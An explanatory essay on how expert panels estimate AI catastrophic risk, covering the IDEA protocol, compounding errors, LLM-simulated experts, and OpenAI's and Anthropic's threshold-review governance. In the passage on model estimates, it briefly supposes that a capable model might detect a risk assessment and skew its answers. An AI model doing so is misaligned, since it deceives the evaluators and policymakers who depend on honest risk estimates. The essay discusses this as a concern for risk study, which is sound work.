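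The estimates are obtained using the IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues used for the Great Barrier Reef. As in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, experts privately give ranges and best guesses before and after a group discussion. Before giving any estimates, participants receive forecasting advice and do simple calibration exercises. These exercises are practice and don't affect how much weight each person gets, unlike the test questions in the classical model.

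Splitting the rating into separate questions is useful because someone who has negotiated with ransomware gangs may know the usual size of a ransom but not how well a language model writes malicious code. However, the same group still answers all the questions. The method also separates severity from likelihood, whereas the Delphi panel's points combine the two.

The disadvantage is that shared errors multiply. In the example above, overestimating each of the six numbers by 20 per cent would make the result almost three times the correct figure (1.2⁶ = 2.99). Independent errors would partly cancel out, but experts who all overestimate AI would make the same mistake at every step.

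To check whether reviewers read the estimates critically, the researchers sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities with explanations, three of which they had falsified. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, and the check resembles a test question, but it involved only one person. It shows only that the specialist could recognise deliberately falsified estimates, not that the original estimates were right.

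### Too few people who know both fields

Estimating a single scenario in this way can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people are qualified to do it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, records the participants' view that meaningful estimates need people who know both the field at risk and how AI is developing. The biologists who misjudged when models would match virologists are an example of what can happen when experts don't know how AI is developing. The shortage may ease as more professionals use AI in their work.

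Good generalist forecasters can compete with specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether they can do so on narrow technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

The other option is to get estimates from a language model. The SaferAI researchers gave a model detailed descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, obtained an estimate in each role and averaged the five. The model's estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. The two groups must therefore have differed, so agreement with one of them isn't strong evidence of accuracy. The model's estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills were also consistent, differing by at most 3.6 percentage points, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

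Five roles played by one model also share that model's training, so they are not independent experts, and averaging their ratings will not remove a mistake the model has learned. The workshop report adds a concern about circularity, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a model's estimate than a human expert's, even if the model is more accurate.

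Few people know both fields, so it makes sense to use them where their answers matter most. The workshop participants suggested varying each estimate to see how much the final result changes. If doubling the number of attackers hardly affects the decision, a generalist's rough figure is enough. Someone who knows both fields is needed when the decision depends on, for example, whether one step has a 5 or a 20 per cent chance of success.

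### Who decides at AI companies

AI companies make related judgements when they decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model with High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model with Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented ones. These definitions fix the severity in advance, leaving assessors to judge whether the model reaches the level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

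OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company consults internal and external specialists and uses threat models, which describe how someone could cause harm with a model despite its safeguards. The committee's members serve because of their positions in the company. Status and seniority predicted accuracy poorly among scientists and clinicians, but safety leaders also have access to test results that outsiders lack.

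Two decisions from 2026 show the kind of judgement involved. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but that none reached High for AI self-improvement. Two months later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

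Outsiders could test that claim by giving the model a protected system and seeing whether it breaks in, but they can't run a similar test of how much damage attackers would do with the model. Capability thresholds are therefore closer to the narrow CVSS metrics, such as whether a user has to open a file, than to a rating of total harm.

A company that rates its own product may also have an interest in the result. Anthropic, another leading developer, has rules that give other people a say in some cases. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company publishes its reasoning in risk reports. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risks. An independent reviewer examines the report if the model is highly capable and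 the company has heavily redacted the published version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

The workshop participants wanted a similar separation, and argued that an organisation that helps a developer should not later audit that developer. Some suggested that developers should produce the first risk model and outsiders should then challenge it with independent information. Independence alone would not make the outsiders accurate, because a reviewer without the test results would have to guess the missing details, as an analyst does when given only a short description of a software flaw.

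### What carries over from vulnerability scoring

AI panels could borrow methods from research on software flaws, such as testing whether candidates understand the severity scale. Questions about the scale have right answers even when questions about the future don't. For example, losses of $500 million and $5 billion are both severe on the scale. As with the CVSS rules, such a test would show whether people use the scale as intended, not whether they can foresee harm.

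Panels could also ask the same people to rate the same risks again later, as Wunder and colleagues did with software flaws after nine months. The flaws had not changed, so a changed rating revealed inconsistency. A changed rating of an AI risk might instead be a sensible response to news, because AI changes a great deal in that time. A panel could avoid this problem by giving assessors the same description of a hypothetical AI model both times and asking how much harm the model would do.

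The findings about particular traits are much harder to transfer to AI risk panels. Knowledge of attack techniques was associated with fewer errors on two CVSS metrics, but there is no reason to expect the same odds ratios when someone judges a threat to democracy. Those studies also needed reference ratings from a standards committee. AI panels could appoint a committee to provide reference ratings, but they would then be measuring agreement with the committee, whose members would have no more experience of AI catastrophes than the panelists.

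Feedback is also slow, because the Delphi panel's forecasts run until September 2030, and even then their accuracy may be hard to judge. Experts gave 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other six more than 5 per cent. If those probabilities are right and business continues as usual, we should expect at least two of the 24 risks to become catastrophic (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1). If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most about 11 per cent. But one event could cause several of these catastrophes, and Saeri and colleagues expect them to be correlated. If they all depended on the same event, the chance of no catastrophe could be as high as 78.5 per cent, so five years without one would be weak evidence that the panel was wrong.

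It would provide even less evidence about which members were accurate, because the average expert rated only about eight risks. By the formula for test length, eight questions as informative as those in the intelligence tournament would have a reliability of only about 0.33. Overlapping risks would provide less information than eight such questions.

Assessors could find out sooner whether smaller predictions were right. One of the SaferAI team's risk models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI models can solve nearly all the tasks on a benchmark called BountyBench. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. The team also wants to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Experiments would be the better test, because AI models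 and attack rates are changing quickly and a rise in ransomware could have other causes.
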